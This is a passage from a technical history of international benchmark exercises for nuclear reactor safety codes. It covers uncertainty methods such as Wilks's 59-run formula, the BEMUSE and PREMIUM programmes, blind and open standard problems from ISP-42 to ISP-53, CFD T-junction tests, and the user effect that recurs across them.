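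The first method for doing this, CSAU, appeared in 1989. Its users ranked the physical processes in the accident and kept fewer than ten uncertain inputs. They ran the code about 100 times, shifting the inputs one at a time, then in pairs. They fitted a polynomial to the results and evaluated it some 50,000 times with random inputs, because running the code itself that many times would have taken far too long. The method's weakness is that every extra input adds many combinations. Trying three values of each of ten inputs in every combination would take 59,049 runs, so the analyst has to discard most inputs at the start, partly on judgement.

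### Wilks's formula

The German organisation GRS proposed a way around this in 1985 and published its first application to reactor cooling in 1994. The method uses a result that the statistician S. S. Wilks published in 1942. The analyst lists the uncertain inputs and gives each a range and a probability distribution. For each run, the analyst draws a random value for every input, puts all the values into the input deck together, and runs the code. After n runs, the analyst has n peak cladding temperatures.

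Let T be the 95th percentile of the calculated peak, the value that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows T, but each random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below it. The runs are independent, so the chance that all n stay below T is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one exceeds it is therefore:

P(largest of n runs > T) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that at least one run exceeds the 95th percentile is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. After 59 runs, the analyst can take the hottest result as an upper limit, with 95% confidence that it lies above the 95th percentile. Engineers call this a 95/95 limit. Fifty-nine runs are enough whether ten inputs are uncertain or sixty, and whatever the shape of the distribution of results.

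The coolest of the same 59 runs gives a lower limit, which falls below the 5th percentile with the same confidence. Each limit has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that both hold is only about 90%.

The hottest of 59 runs also depends a good deal on chance. If the calculated peaks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 K, the true 95th percentile is about 100 K above the average. In nine samples out of ten, the hottest of 59 runs is between 100 and 190 K above the average, so two analysts with identical inputs could easily report limits 50 K apart. An analyst who makes more runs can use a less extreme result. The second hottest of 93 runs, the fourth hottest of 153 and the fifth hottest of 181 all meet the same 95/95 standard. With 181 runs, the range that covers nine samples out of ten narrows to about 100 to 140 K above the average. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's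 *BEMUSE Phase III Report* (2007) therefore recommends 150 to 200 runs, especially when the calculated upper limit is close to the legal limit.

The formula requires simple random draws, because methods that spread the input values more evenly make the runs depend on each other, and the multiplication no longer holds. All the runs must also finish. A code is more likely to crash in some conditions than in others, so leaving out the crashed runs could remove the hottest cases. One cautious remedy is to make more runs and count each crashed run as hotter than all the completed ones. With one crash in 93 runs, for example, the hottest completed run counts as the second hottest, which still satisfies the formula.

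### What the formula does not cover

The 95% applies to what the code would calculate if the analyst's input ranges were right, not to what a reactor would do. Suppose the reference calculation, with every input at its best-estimate value, gives 1,100 K, and well-chosen ranges would put the 95th percentile at 1,250 K. If an analyst makes every range half as wide as it should be, the 95th percentile falls to roughly 1,175 K. The 59 runs will then usually give a limit a little above 1,175 K, and the statistics will not show that it is too low. Even ten thousand runs would only estimate the 1,175 K more precisely, without correcting the error.

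Missing physics causes a similar failure. In ISP-31, none of the codes could model how molten absorber material attacked the fuel cladding, and varying their inputs would not have added that process. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase VI Report* (2011) states that an uncertainty analysis "cannot compensate for code deficiencies" and that the code must suit the accident.

The University of Pisa developed a different method that needs no input ranges. Its analysts collect the differences between calculation and measurement in many earlier experiments, and extrapolate them to the plant. This captures errors from missing physics, provided that the same physics was missing in the earlier comparisons and mattered about as much. The method needs a large set of relevant experiments, and it cannot show which part of the code caused the error. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods,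 Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011), written by four coordinators of the committee's programme on the subject, reports that only Pisa had built the necessary database, and only for two codes.

The agency's two BEMUSE reports say that the method has no formal analytical procedure for deriving uncertainties, while the paper by Glaeser and colleagues calls it "based on fundamental statistics". D'Auria, who helped develop the method, is one of the paper's four authors.

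### The Uncertainty Methods Study, 1995–1997

In 1989 a report for the committee had recommended developing and comparing such methods. Five years later a workshop heard presentations of eight methods and concluded that somebody should compare them step by step. The committee approved the Uncertainty Methods Study in December 1994, and it ran from May 1995 to June 1997. (The agency's 2011 report gives 1996 as the starting year, but the 2017 one dates the first of five workshops to May 1995.)

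The participants reused the Japanese test from ISP-26 because it was so well documented.

| Organisation | Code | How it built the band |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pisa | RELAP5/MOD2 and CATHARE 2 | Extrapolated errors from earlier experiments |
| AEA Technology, UK | RELAP5/MOD3.2 | Chose reasonable input ranges and combined their values pessimistically, without statistics |
| GRS, Germany | ATHLET | Random inputs and Wilks's formula |
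| IPSN, France (later IRSN) | CATHARE 2 | Random inputs and Wilks's formula |
| ENUSA, Spain | RELAP5/MOD3.2 | Random inputs and Wilks's formula |

Together they made about 340 runs. They calculated bands for the pressure, the remaining water and the temperature of one heated rod over time, and for four single values, including the two temperature peaks. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2011 report, the data fell within the bands. The methods gave similar bands for the pressure and the remaining water, but "significant differences" appeared for the peak temperature of the hot rod. The report does not give the widths of the bands in kelvin.

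The bands contained the data, which is encouraging but weak evidence. ISP-26 had ended in 1991, so every team could have known the result, and a wide enough band can contain almost any measurement. The differences in width between the bands are more informative. The three teams that used Wilks's formula followed essentially the same statistical procedure, so the formula cannot explain why their bands differed. The report attributes differences between methods of this kind to the accuracy of each team's reference calculation, its model of the test rig, and the ranges it gave its inputs. Pisa's two bands also differed, possibly because the university used ten experiments for RELAP5 and only five for CATHARE.

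A simplified formula shows why the input ranges matter so much. If the inputs vary independently and the code responds roughly in proportion, then:

s_y² ≈ Σ (∂y/∂x_i)² · s_i²

where s_y is the standard deviation of the result y, s_i is the standard deviation the analyst assigned to input x_i, and ∂y/∂x_i is again the code's sensitivity to that input. An analyst who doubles every s_i doubles the width of the band. In the earlier exercises, analysts with the same code disagreed because they chose different values of x_i. In this study they could also disagree because they chose different values of s_i.

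### BEMUSE and the LOFT test

The committee followed the study with a larger programme, BEMUSE (Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation), which ran from 2004 to 2010. Its first half returned to L2-5, the large-break test in the LOFT reactor that analysts had predicted in ISP-13. The teams first recalculated the test as well as they could. *The BEMUSE Programme*, a paper on this part of the work, reports that the results were significantly less dispersed than in ISP-13. Better codes probably contributed, but the measurements had also been known for more than twenty years, and the teams used the University of Pisa's Fourier method to check their models against them.

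Eleven teams then calculated uncertainty bands, but one submitted too late for the organisers to include it in the comparison. The remaining ten came from nine organisations in seven countries. Nine of these teams drew input values at random and used Wilks's formula, while the Pisa team used its own method. Each team chose which inputs to treat as uncertain. The table combines measurements from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2007 report with band widths from Glaeser and colleagues.

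| Quantity | Measured | Width of the ten bands | Bands that missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First peak of cladding temperature | 1,062 K | 138 to 471 K | 1 |
| Second peak of cladding temperature | 1,077 K | 127 to 599 K | 1 |
| Accumulators start | 16.8 s | 0.7 to 5.1 s (Pisa 15.5 s) | 4 |
| All rods rewetted | 65 s | 10 s to more than 78 s | 0 |

According to the 2007 report, eight of the ten teams had uncertainty bands that contained the data for everything connected with cladding temperature, including its course over time. For the start of the accumulators and the pressure in the upper part of the vessel, six did so, "roughly". The report calls this "quite satisfactory".

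That is generous for the accumulators. If the input ranges are right, a measurement should fall between the lowest and highest of 59 runs about 97% of the time, because it is equally likely to hold any rank among the sixty values and falls outside only if it is the highest or lowest. Nearly all of the bands should therefore have contained the measured time. The four that missed were all too early, and a fifth, from the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), only just reached it. In these teams' calculations, the pressure fell too fast. Because the errors are in the same direction, they probably have a common cause, and the ten bands provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

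The counts do not show how much the temperature bands varied in width. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety and the Technical University of Catalonia both used RELAP5/MOD3.3. The Korean band for the first peak was the widest, at 471 K, partly because the team had allowed too high a value for the heat conducted across the gap between fuel and cladding. The Catalan band was among the narrowest, and it was the only one that missed the measurement. Its lower end was too high because the team had the highest reference calculation of the ten and put a narrow band around it. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland made the opposite error on the second peak, with a low reference value and a band that extended very little above it.

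The number of bands that contain the data should be considered together with their width. A band 599 K wide is likely to contain the data but gives little information about the accident. A regulator would look mainly at the upper end of each band, where the teams differed by up to 150 K for the first peak and 200 K for the second.

A good result on L2-5 is also limited evidence that a code will work for a commercial plant. The LOFT core was only 1.68 metres tall, and water had rewetted all of it by about 65 seconds. In a commercial reactor this takes 200 to 450 seconds, so errors in calculating the reflood have much longer to grow.

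### The same exercise for a full-size plant

For that reason, the second half of BEMUSE simulated a large break at Zion, an American power station. No such accident had happened there, so the participants had no measurements to check their uncertainty bands against and could only compare the bands with one another.

The organisers tried to reduce the disagreement in advance. The Catalan team, with Pisa, supplied the plant data and ready-made input decks for two of the codes. CEA, GRS and the Catalan team drew up a list of twenty uncertain inputs with recommended ranges, including the reactor's initial power (within 2%), the decay heat after shutdown (within 8%) and the containment pressure (within 15%). The list covered the state of the plant and the properties of the fuel, but each team had to judge the uncertainty of the formulas in its own code.

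The fourteen calculations gave reference values for the highest cladding temperature from 1,185 K (the Japanese organisation JNES) to 1,326 K (the Russian design bureau Gidropress), a narrower spread than for LOFT. But the fourteen uncertainty bands all overlapped only between 1,221 and 1,238 K, a range of 17 K. At least one team had therefore put the upper end of its band at 1,238 K, 88 K below the value that Gidropress considered most likely. If the true peak lay outside that 17 K range, at least one band was wrong.

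As in ISP-27, the large number of teams exaggerates the disagreement. Even so, the bands were meant to account for the kind of difference that separated the reference calculations. Glaeser and colleagues give those reference calculations as one reason for the small overlap. Another is that Gidropress, JNES and the Swiss team varied only the recommended inputs. They left out the uncertainty of the code's own models, in effect treating its formulas for boiling and heat transfer as exact.

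Common ranges would not have removed the disagreement entirely. In earlier phases, the teams made the same single change to an input and still obtained different effects, because their codes and models responded differently to it. With common ranges, the teams would agree on s_i in the formula above but not on ∂y/∂x_i.

The exercise did produce a ranking of the inputs. The teams found that the temperature depended most on how well the fuel pellets conduct heat, the containment pressure, the decay heat, and two aspects of heat transfer from a rod that is drying out or already dry. Future analysts can use this list to check for omissions and decide where better measurements would most narrow the uncertainty band.

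### Replies to the user effect in uncertainty analysis

The user effect also appears in uncertainty methods, a finding that Glaeser and colleagues call "the most outstanding outcome" of BEMUSE. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2011 report says the differences "raise concerns about the validity of the results". Both nevertheless describe the methods as mature enough for licensing and give several arguments for this view.

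One defence of uncertainty bands is that users of pessimistic codes also choose a nodalization and code options, so their answers would differ too. Nobody would see the disagreement because each applicant submits one number and calls it safe. This is a fair argument for bands over the older practice, but it does not show that any particular band is right.

Glaeser and colleagues also argue that analysts with different experience can acceptably arrive at different uncertainty bands. That is reasonable in research, but a regulator usually receives one band from one applicant and cannot tell whether a more experienced team would have put the upper end 150 K higher. Such differences are therefore better treated as a reason to ask a second team to repeat the analysis. In Brazilian licensing, for example, Pisa's method was used to check the manufacturer's analysis of the Angra-2 plant.

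Both sources advise analysts to get the reference calculation right before worrying about the number of random runs, since the runs scatter around it. They also recommend justifying input ranges by comparison with experiments. Some BEMUSE teams had set the ranges for important inputs too narrow because they relied on expert judgement without enough experience of testing the code. The recommendation on input ranges led directly to the committee's next exercise.

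### PREMIUM: deriving the ranges from experiments

PREMIUM, which began in Paris in February 2012, dealt with reflood. Sixteen organisations took part, some with more than one contribution. They had to use the errors in a code's results to estimate the uncertainty of the formulas inside it.

In a simplified version of the calculation, an analyst puts a multiplier, normally 1, in front of a heat transfer formula. The code calculates that a point on a rod rewets at 200 seconds, but the measured time is 220 seconds. If raising the multiplier by 0.1 brings the rewetting forward by 10 seconds, a multiplier of 0.8 would have matched the measurement. Repeating this for many points might give values from 0.8 to 1.0, with an average of 0.9. The analyst can then recalibrate the code by setting the multiplier to 0.9, with a range of 0.8 to 1.0, or leave it at 1 and widen the range to include the error,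 for example 0.8 to 1.2.

The real methods handled several formulas at once. CEA offered participants one called CIRCÉ, Pisa offered one based on its Fourier measure, and other teams brought their own. The teams derived their ranges from six tests in a reflood rig called FEBA, put these ranges back into the code, and calculated bands for two sets of tests. The first set was the same six FEBA tests, which checked only that the procedure was consistent. The second set came from another rig, PERICLES, and the teams calculated those tests blind.

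For FEBA, most teams' bands contained the measurements, though the widths varied a lot. For PERICLES, the share of measurements inside the bands was clearly lower and "far from the expected value", according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2017 report. The report attributes the failure to significant differences between the two rigs. If so, the result is a serious warning for plant calculations, because a power station differs from any reflood rig much more than two such rigs differ from each other. However, PREMIUM covered only one phase of one type of accident, so ranges for other processes may carry over better.

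Some teams tried their method with and without recalibration and got better results for PERICLES without it. The example above suggests why. If the second rig needs a multiplier of 1.15, the recalibrated range of 0.8 to 1.0 misses it, while the wider range around 1 contains it. The developers of a system code have usually fitted its formulas to many experiments, so an analyst who shifts them to suit one rig loses some of that information. Teams that recalibrated also sometimes derived ranges narrower than the accuracy of the measurements behind them, which is physically unrealistic. The report recommends against recalibration but asks for further study.

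Another finding is that the range derived for one formula depends on which others the analyst included. Suppose errors in a result have a standard deviation of 10%, and two formulas affect it equally. An analyst who includes only one of them will attribute the whole 10% to it. One who includes both will give each about 7%, because 7² + 7² is roughly 10². A third analyst who copies the 7% for one formula and leaves out the other will get a band that is too narrow. Published ranges are therefore safe to use only as a complete set.

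The method for deriving the ranges affected the results more than the choice of code did. Participants using the same method and the same version of the same code still obtained significantly different bands, so the user effect had appeared again. According to the report's list of participants, CEA and the Belgian organisation Bel V both used CIRCÉ with the same version of CATHARE. The report lists differences in the input deck, the formulas chosen for study and the measurements used for fitting as possible causes. So far, every procedure the committee had introduced to replace a judgement still required some judgement.

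PREMIUM also tested a method for scoring bands developed by the French institute IRSN. It gives one score for how narrow a band is and another for how close the prediction comes to the measurement. This prevents teams from doing well simply by submitting very wide bands, as they could when the organisers only counted how many bands contained the data. But the participants had not agreed on what makes a band acceptable, and the report lists this among the questions still to settle.

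### SAPIUM and ATRIUM

The report's main proposal was a document of good practice, and it sketched what this should contain:

- a clear statement of the plant, the accident and the results that matter;
- a set of experiments wide enough to represent the accident, ranked by how relevant they are;
- one frozen version of the code, with a nodalization consistent between the test rigs and the plant;
- a justified method for deriving the input ranges, including how to combine several experiments;
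- a check of the resulting bands against data, with an agreed measure of success.

The second item involves a compromise. Experiments that closely resemble the accident give relevant ranges, but those ranges may fail when applied to other experiments, as the FEBA ranges did. Ranges from a broader set of experiments carry over better, but the set may include tests in which the code fails for reasons unrelated to the accident.

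The document became SAPIUM, short for "Systematic Approach for Input Uncertainty quantification of the physical Models in thermal-hydraulic codes". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists it as a guidance report in its 2020 series of committee reports. Like the 1998 report on reducing the user effect, it sets out what careful analysts should do, but guidance alone cannot show that different teams who follow it will reach similar uncertainty bands.

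ATRIUM, the follow-up exercise, is meant to test this by having teams apply the approach to experiments. As of early 2026, the agency's list of reports, which includes restricted ones, has no ATRIUM report. The committee has therefore not yet published an answer to PREMIUM's open question of whether ranges derived from one rig can contain the data from another. Meanwhile, it has asked for uncertainty estimates in other kinds of exercise, including a 2017 comparison of codes for fuel rods during a sudden power surge, and ISP-53 also has an uncertainty task.

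## 1999–2026: newer reactor designs, finer flow models and the exercises under way

While the uncertainty programmes went back to experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, the committee set new problems. Several involved flows that system codes model poorly, such as layers of gas in a large vessel or cold water spreading sideways around a ring.

### ISP-42: cooling without pumps

ISP-42 used PANDA, a rig at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. According to ENSI (2011), the Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate, the tests simulated the containment and passive safety systems of the SBWR, a boiling water reactor designed by General Electric. These passive systems have no pumps. Steam rises into condensers in a pool of water, and the condensed water drains back by gravity.

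The forces that drive such a flow are small. At three times atmospheric pressure, steam at its boiling point has a density of about 1.65 kilograms per cubic metre, and nitrogen at the same temperature about 2.5. Over a height of ten metres, this difference produces a driving pressure of roughly 85 pascals, whereas a reactor's main pumps supply several hundred thousand pascals. An error of 20 pascals in the estimated resistance of a passive circuit changes the calculated flow by about an eighth, but the same error in a pumped loop would have almost no effect. The calculation must also place the nitrogen correctly, because nitrogen collects in the condensers and slows condensation.

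Most participants used lumped codes, which treat each room or vessel as one or a few well-mixed volumes. They calculated the tests first blind and then open. The Italian agency ENEA and the French CEA, for example, calculated three of the test phases with CATHARE and substantially improved their model for the open calculations. *ISP42 (PANDA Tests) Open Phase Comparison Report* (Lübbesmeyer and Aksan, 2003) compares the participants' open calculations.

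An NRC report covers several codes' calculations of PANDA, though possibly not of the same tests. All the codes predicted the overall behaviour well, including the pressure, the flow rates and the loss of water from the pools. They were limited in predicting three-dimensional effects such as mixing and recirculation inside the vessels. Similarly, lumped codes in ISP-29 underestimated the layering of hydrogen. The PANDA experiment remained useful after the original exercise, for which the American code TRACE was not ready. By 2011, Swiss researchers had chosen ISP-42 as the first test case for running a system code together with a finer flow code.

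### ISP-43: a slug of unborated water

Pressurised water reactors carry boric acid in their cooling water because boron absorbs neutrons. Pure water from the secondary side can leak through a steam generator tube and collect in the reactor's cooling system. When a pump starts, it pushes this slug of pure water towards the core, where it could restart the chain reaction. Nuclear Engineering International describes the exercise as a test of boron mixing in the ring-shaped downcomer.

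Safety here depends on the lowest boron concentration that reaches any part of the core, not on the average. If the slug fills a quarter of the ring, a model that treats the ring as one volume calculates three quarters of the normal boron concentration everywhere, while in reality one side of the core might receive water with almost no boron.

The exercise therefore focused on computational fluid dynamics (CFD). A CFD code divides the space into hundreds of thousands or millions of cells and calculates the flow between them in three dimensions. Scheuerer (2002), who simulated the experiment for the German organisation GRS, reports that it took place at the University of Maryland in a scaled-down model of the Three Mile Island reactor, with a detailed copy of the reactor vessel. Another German team calculated one of the tests afterwards in *Post Test Calculation with CFX-4 of the OECD/CSNI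 International Standard Problem*. Their calculation reproduced the structure of the flow and the shape of the advancing front well, but deviated from the measurements at some points. Local deviations like these matter most in a dilution accident, so "qualitatively good agreement" is less reassuring here than it would be for a pressure curve. The team also found that buoyancy had a noticeable effect, although momentum controlled most of the mixing.

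CFD still needs fitted formulas, because no practical grid can resolve every eddy in a reactor. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Assessment of Computational Fluid Dynamics (CFD) for Nuclear Reactor Safety Problems* (2008) attributes the success of system codes to a very large set of formulas, derived from one-dimensional experiments, whose range of validity analysts have examined closely. Comparable data for three-dimensional flow were very sparse. The report lists twenty-two safety problems where CFD would help, and suggests further comparisons with experiments, on a smaller scale than an ISP.

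### The T-junction test: three yardsticks and three winners

The first of these comparisons began in 2009 and concerned the mixing of hot and cold water in a T-shaped pipe junction. The temperature near the wall fluctuates where they meet, and the repeated expansion and contraction can crack the metal, as happened at the French plant Civaux-1 in 1998. *A CFD Benchmarking Exercise Based on Flow Mixing in a T-Junction* (Smith, Mahaffy and Angele, 2011) describes the exercise. The Swedish company Vattenfall sent 9 litres a second of water at 19 °C through a pipe 140 millimetres wide, and added 6 litres a second at 36 °C from a 100-millimetre branch above it. Participants had to predict the velocities and temperatures downstream.

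The organisers invited about 750 people. Sixty-five registered, from 22 countries, and 29 submitted results by the deadline of 30 April 2010. The organisers released the measurements twelve days later. Each participant could submit only once and could not withdraw after the deadline. The published comparison identifies submissions by number, which makes a poor result less damaging to the participant. It does not explain why more than half of those who registered never submitted. Many may only have wanted the specification, and the calculations also required a great deal of computing.

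The test was blind in the usual sense but not double-blind. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Report of the OECD/NEA-Vattenfall T-Junction Benchmark Exercise* (2011) confirms that the data were previously unreleased. However, an earlier paper on the same rig had reported temperature peaks at 3, 4 and 6 hertz for other ratios of the two flows. A participant who knew that paper could expect a peak between 3 and 4 hertz at the ratio used here, and the measured peak was near 3.5 hertz.

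Unlike the ISPs, this exercise ranked its participants. For each curve, the organisers calculated the average distance between calculation and measurement:

M = (1/N) · Σ |C_i − D_i|

C_i is the calculated value at point i, D_i the measured one, and N the number of points. They ranked the submissions on each curve and added up the ranks, separately for velocity and temperature. For a third list, they counted how often each submission reproduced the 3.5-hertz peak, out of more than thirty places where the measured velocities had one. The table shows six of the submissions.

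| Submission | Code | Cells (millions) | Velocity rank (of 27) | Temperature rank (of 28) | Peaks matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S20 | FLUENT | 70.5 | 1 | 8 (tied) | 23 |
| S8 | STAR-CCM+ | 13.2 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| S4 | FLUENT | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 27 |
| S24 | OpenFOAM | 8 | 5 | 21 | 9 |
| S21 | Nek5000 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| S3 | CFX | 0.97 | 8 | 27 | 5 or fewer |

A different calculation came first on each list. The frequency of the fluctuations matters a great deal for thermal fatigue, because the wall smooths out the fast ones and most of the risk comes from frequencies up to several hertz. S21, the best on temperature, matched only eight peaks. Publishing only one of the three lists would have misled readers about which calculation to trust.

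Adding ranks also discards the size of the errors. On the velocity curves that Smith and colleagues plot, the four top submissions all lie within the measurement uncertainty, so these curves give no basis for ranking them, yet their total scores range from 75 to 184. The organisers describe the ranking as only a way of extracting summary information. When they checked it with a second measure of error, only two pairs of neighbouring submissions changed places.

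The choice of turbulence model had the clearest effect. Large eddy simulations, which calculate the large eddies directly and use a formula only for those smaller than a grid cell, took the first nine places on both velocity and temperature. Other methods average over most or all of the eddies. Participants who used SAS-SST, one of the hybrid models, did consistently badly.

Among calculations with the same turbulence model, a finer grid generally helped. But halving the width of every cell produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computer has about sixteen times as much work. More cells also didn't always give better results, since S20 had more than three times as many as S21 and predicted temperature less accurately. The organisers suspect that where the analyst puts the cells is crucial.

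The analysts' choices therefore mattered as much here as in system codes. Eight submissions used FLUENT, and their velocity predictions ranked from first to twenty-second. The analysts used different versions, grids and turbulence models, so the spread is not strictly a user effect by the committee's definition. The practical result is the same, because the name of the code is a poor guide to the quality of the answer.

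Later blind tests had similar results. In the third of the series, nineteen participants predicted how a jet wears away a layer of light gas in the PANDA vessel. *Synthesis of the OECD/NEA-PSI CFD benchmark exercise* reports that the predictions varied widely and that very few were accurate on the most important variables. The organisers ranked the submissions but left each participant to explain its own errors, so the exercise does not show why the predictions failed. The NEA planned another blind test for 2023 and 2024 on a T-junction whose branch is closed except for a small leak. *An NEA/OECD benchmark-experiment for the validation of CFD* describes the data for it.

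### ISP-50: old errors in a new design

ISP-50 returned to testing codes on a whole cooling system. In the Korean APR1400 reactor, emergency water enters the downcomer directly through nozzles in the vessel wall, not through the main pipes. If one of these nozzles breaks, steam from the core has to cross the top of the downcomer to escape, and it meets cold water coming in through the other nozzles. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) used its ATLAS rig to simulate a break with half a nozzle's cross-section. It chose that size because, under an American industry requirement, the core should stay covered for breaks up to about this size.

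*OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test* (Choi, Baek and colleagues, 2011) describes how KAERI ran the exercise. The committee approved it in December 2008, and KAERI carried out the test in July 2009, after the participants had agreed the specification. KAERI had performed the same test a year earlier, and the two results agreed closely. This showed that the rig added little scatter, a better check on the reference data than most earlier exercises had. KAERI sent out the actual test conditions but withheld the results until it had received the blind calculations, 17 of them from 13 organisations. The open phase brought 16 calculations from 11 organisations, two of them new, so at least four of the blind teams had left. The final report came out in February 2012, more than three years after approval and about a year later than the timetable in the committee's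 rules.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *ATLAS Test, SB-DVI-09* (2012) reports "great user effects", especially in the blind phase. It sorted the calculations into four groups by similarity of code and found no group better than the others. Some of the errors were already familiar:

- Most teams calculated too high a pressure on the secondary side, as in ISP-9. Those who modelled the heat escaping from the rig did better.
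- The flow of the steam-water mixture through the break varied widely between teams. A few adjusted their discharge coefficients to match it, which the report discourages.
- Only three of the sixteen open calculations cleared the same loop seals as the experiment. There are four seals, each of which clears or stays plugged, so guesswork would produce the right pattern about once in sixteen tries.

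The report considers the location of the cleared seals unimportant for safety, but the time at which the first one clears affects everything afterwards.

One source of error, unrelated to physics, was the amount of water in each team's model. When the organisers compared it with the amount in the rig, only about half the calculations were within their limit of around 5% error. The errors in volume were much larger on the secondary side than on the primary side. Teams can check a volume against a drawing before running a calculation, so this part of the user effect was avoidable.

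The new feature of ISP-50 was the mixing in the downcomer. In the test, the cold emergency water mixed almost at once with the hot water already there. Most calculations instead had cold water on one side of the downcomer and hot water on the other, even low down in the vessel. The teams had generally divided the downcomer into four to eight sectors. This approach had improved the results in ISP-5, but in ISP-50 the divided models predicted too little mixing, probably because the codes handle sideways momentum between sectors poorly. Finer division helps only if the code also describes the exchange between the parts. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which used a three-dimensional model of the vessel, predicted the mixing better than the others.

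Choi, Baek and colleagues (2011), in *Lessons learned from the 50th OECD International Standard Problem*, report the familiar result that most open calculations reproduced the pressure excellently but not the water level in the core. The core was partly uncovered during the test, and the hottest cladding was at the side of the core instead of the centre. It reached only 587.7 K (about 315 °C), far below the legal limit, so ISP-50 provides little evidence of how well the codes calculate a severe heat-up.

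Average errors on the Fourier measure were about 12 to 19% smaller in the open phase than in the blind phase, depending on the part of the accident. That is a modest gain for teams that had been given the experimental results, and part of it may have arisen because some blind participants dropped out.

### IRIS: missiles and concrete

All these exercises involve fluids, and many of the codes share formulas. An exercise with different physics and software helps show whether wide blind scatter is peculiar to that field. In 2010 the committee organised one, called IRIS, on what happens when a missile, such as part of a crashing aircraft, hits a reinforced concrete wall. The participants, mostly structural engineers, predicted blind the results of two new tests at the Finnish research centre VTT. A soft missile crumpled and bent the slab in one test, and a hard missile punched through it in the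 other.

The predictions again scattered widely. Part of the reason is probably that punching has a threshold. In simplified form, the speed v_r at which the missile leaves the back of the wall is:

v_r = √(v² − v_p²)

Here v is the impact speed and v_p is the minimum speed needed to get through the wall. If a missile arrives at 135 metres per second, an analyst who calculates a v_p of 120 gets an exit speed of 62, one who calculates 130 gets 36, and one who calculates 140 concludes that the wall holds. Their values of v_p differ by no more than 17%, but they disagree about whether the wall stops the missile. The temperature escalation in a melting core amplifies small differences in a similar way.

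A second round in 2012 gave the teams more data on the concrete and let them recalibrate their models. The IRIS results suggest that the scatter in the reactor exercises does not come mainly from features peculiar to system codes, although a single exercise in another field cannot show how general the scatter is.

### ISP-51, ISP-52 and ISP-53

It is unclear what became of ISP-51. The NEA's notes on the next two exercises do not mention it. The count of fifty-six assumed that no number after 43 had dropped out, so it may be one too high.

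ISP-52 is based on a test in the German PKL rig in which several steam generator tubes break at once. In the Doel-2 accident, the subject of ISP-20, only one tube broke. With more tubes broken, more radioactive water reaches the secondary side before the operators can equalise the pressures. After a blind and an open phase, a third part applies the lessons to full-size power stations, for which there are no measurements to compare with the calculations.

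According to the NEA, ENEA hosted a meeting on it in Italy in July 2025, with nearly 30 experts from 13 countries. Framatome, the rig's operator, has since dismantled PKL, so nobody can repeat the test, as KAERI did for ISP-50, or run another to resolve doubts about the data.

ISP-53 deals with the reflooding of a core whose fuel rods have swollen. When cladding overheats during a loss-of-coolant accident, the gas inside the rod can make it swell and narrow the cooling water channels. In a typical 17-by-17 fuel assembly, the rods are 9.5 millimetres wide and their centres 12.6 millimetres apart, which leaves about 88 square millimetres of flow area per rod. That area falls to about 57 square millimetres if every rod's diameter grows by 20%, and to about 34 if the rods swell until they touch.

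The French safety authority ASNR supplied tests from its COAL programme, which used electrically heated bundles of 49 full-length rods. According to the NEA, the exercise started with an open phase on two tests with undeformed rods, followed by a blind phase on two tests with ballooned rods. A third phase, which began in the summer of 2025, revisits the ballooned rods with the measurements available.

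This order is better than the usual one. In most earlier exercises with both phases, participants recalculated the test they had already predicted, so it was hard to tell whether they had improved their models or only tuned them to that test. In ISP-53 they could adjust their models to the undeformed bundle and then had to predict a different one. Sound adjustments should have helped there too. A poor prediction would be harder to interpret, because a model can be right for straight rods and lack the physics of swollen ones.

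In every phase, the participants also calculate how uncertain inputs affect their results. These uncertainty estimates can then be checked against a second set of tests. PREMIUM's participants failed a similar check, but this one is easier because both sets of tests come from the same programme. The NEA's notes on ISP-52 and ISP-53 give no figures for the spread of the calculations, their accuracy or the width of the uncertainty bands.

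### The International Atomic Energy Agency's exercises

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs its own "international collaborative standard problems", which Jong-Ho Choi describes in *IAEA Programme to Support Development and Validation of Advanced Design and Safety*. They resemble the committee's exercises, but a wider group of countries takes part and the subjects include reactor types that matter less to the NEA's members. One concerned small breaks in heavy-water reactors. Another used a rig at Oregon State University that models a small reactor whose steam generator sits inside the reactor vessel. Seventeen institutions from seven countries joined it, including three each from China and India, neither of which belongs to the NEA. A Chinese institute also took part in the committee's ISP-50.

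The Oregon exercise had three phases, called double-blind, blind and open. Here "double-blind" means that the participants calculated the accident before the experiment took place, not that they had no earlier data from the rig. If the participants receive the actual starting conditions for the second phase, comparing their first two sets of results shows how much of the error in the first set came from the experiment's departure from its plan.

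The IAEA also organises coordinated research projects, some of which compare codes without any experiment. In one, seven teams simulated a loss of all electrical power at a Canadian-designed heavy-water reactor. Choi gives the mean and standard deviation of the teams' calculated times for each event. The last column gives the standard deviation as a share of the mean.

| Event | Mean (hours) | Standard deviation (hours) | Share of mean |
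|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generators dry out | 2.1 | 0.4 | 19% |
| Heavy water around the fuel channels starts to boil | 3.9 | 1.0 | 26% |
| That water has boiled away | 11.4 | 2.2 | 19% |
| Water in the surrounding vault starts to boil | 13.3 | 4.2 | 32% |
| Containment fails | 26.9 | 14.2 | 53% |
| Vessel holding the fuel channels fails | 45.7 | 11.4 | 25% |

The teams disagreed most about when the containment fails, which is the result that matters most to people living nearby. One standard deviation either side of the mean runs from about 13 to 41 hours. Emergency planners could take that range as a warning not to rely on any one calculation, but it is not an uncertainty band, because no measurement exists to show whether the true failure time lies inside it and several teams used versions of the same code.

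### Machine-learning models

The NEA has also started a benchmark for machine-learning models. Its first subject is the critical heat flux, the heat load at which steam blankets a hot surface and the surface temperature jumps. This subject suits models fitted to data because engineers have thousands of measurements from heated tubes but no complete theory. Participants train their models on a large shared set of measurements, and the organisers withhold others for a blind comparison.

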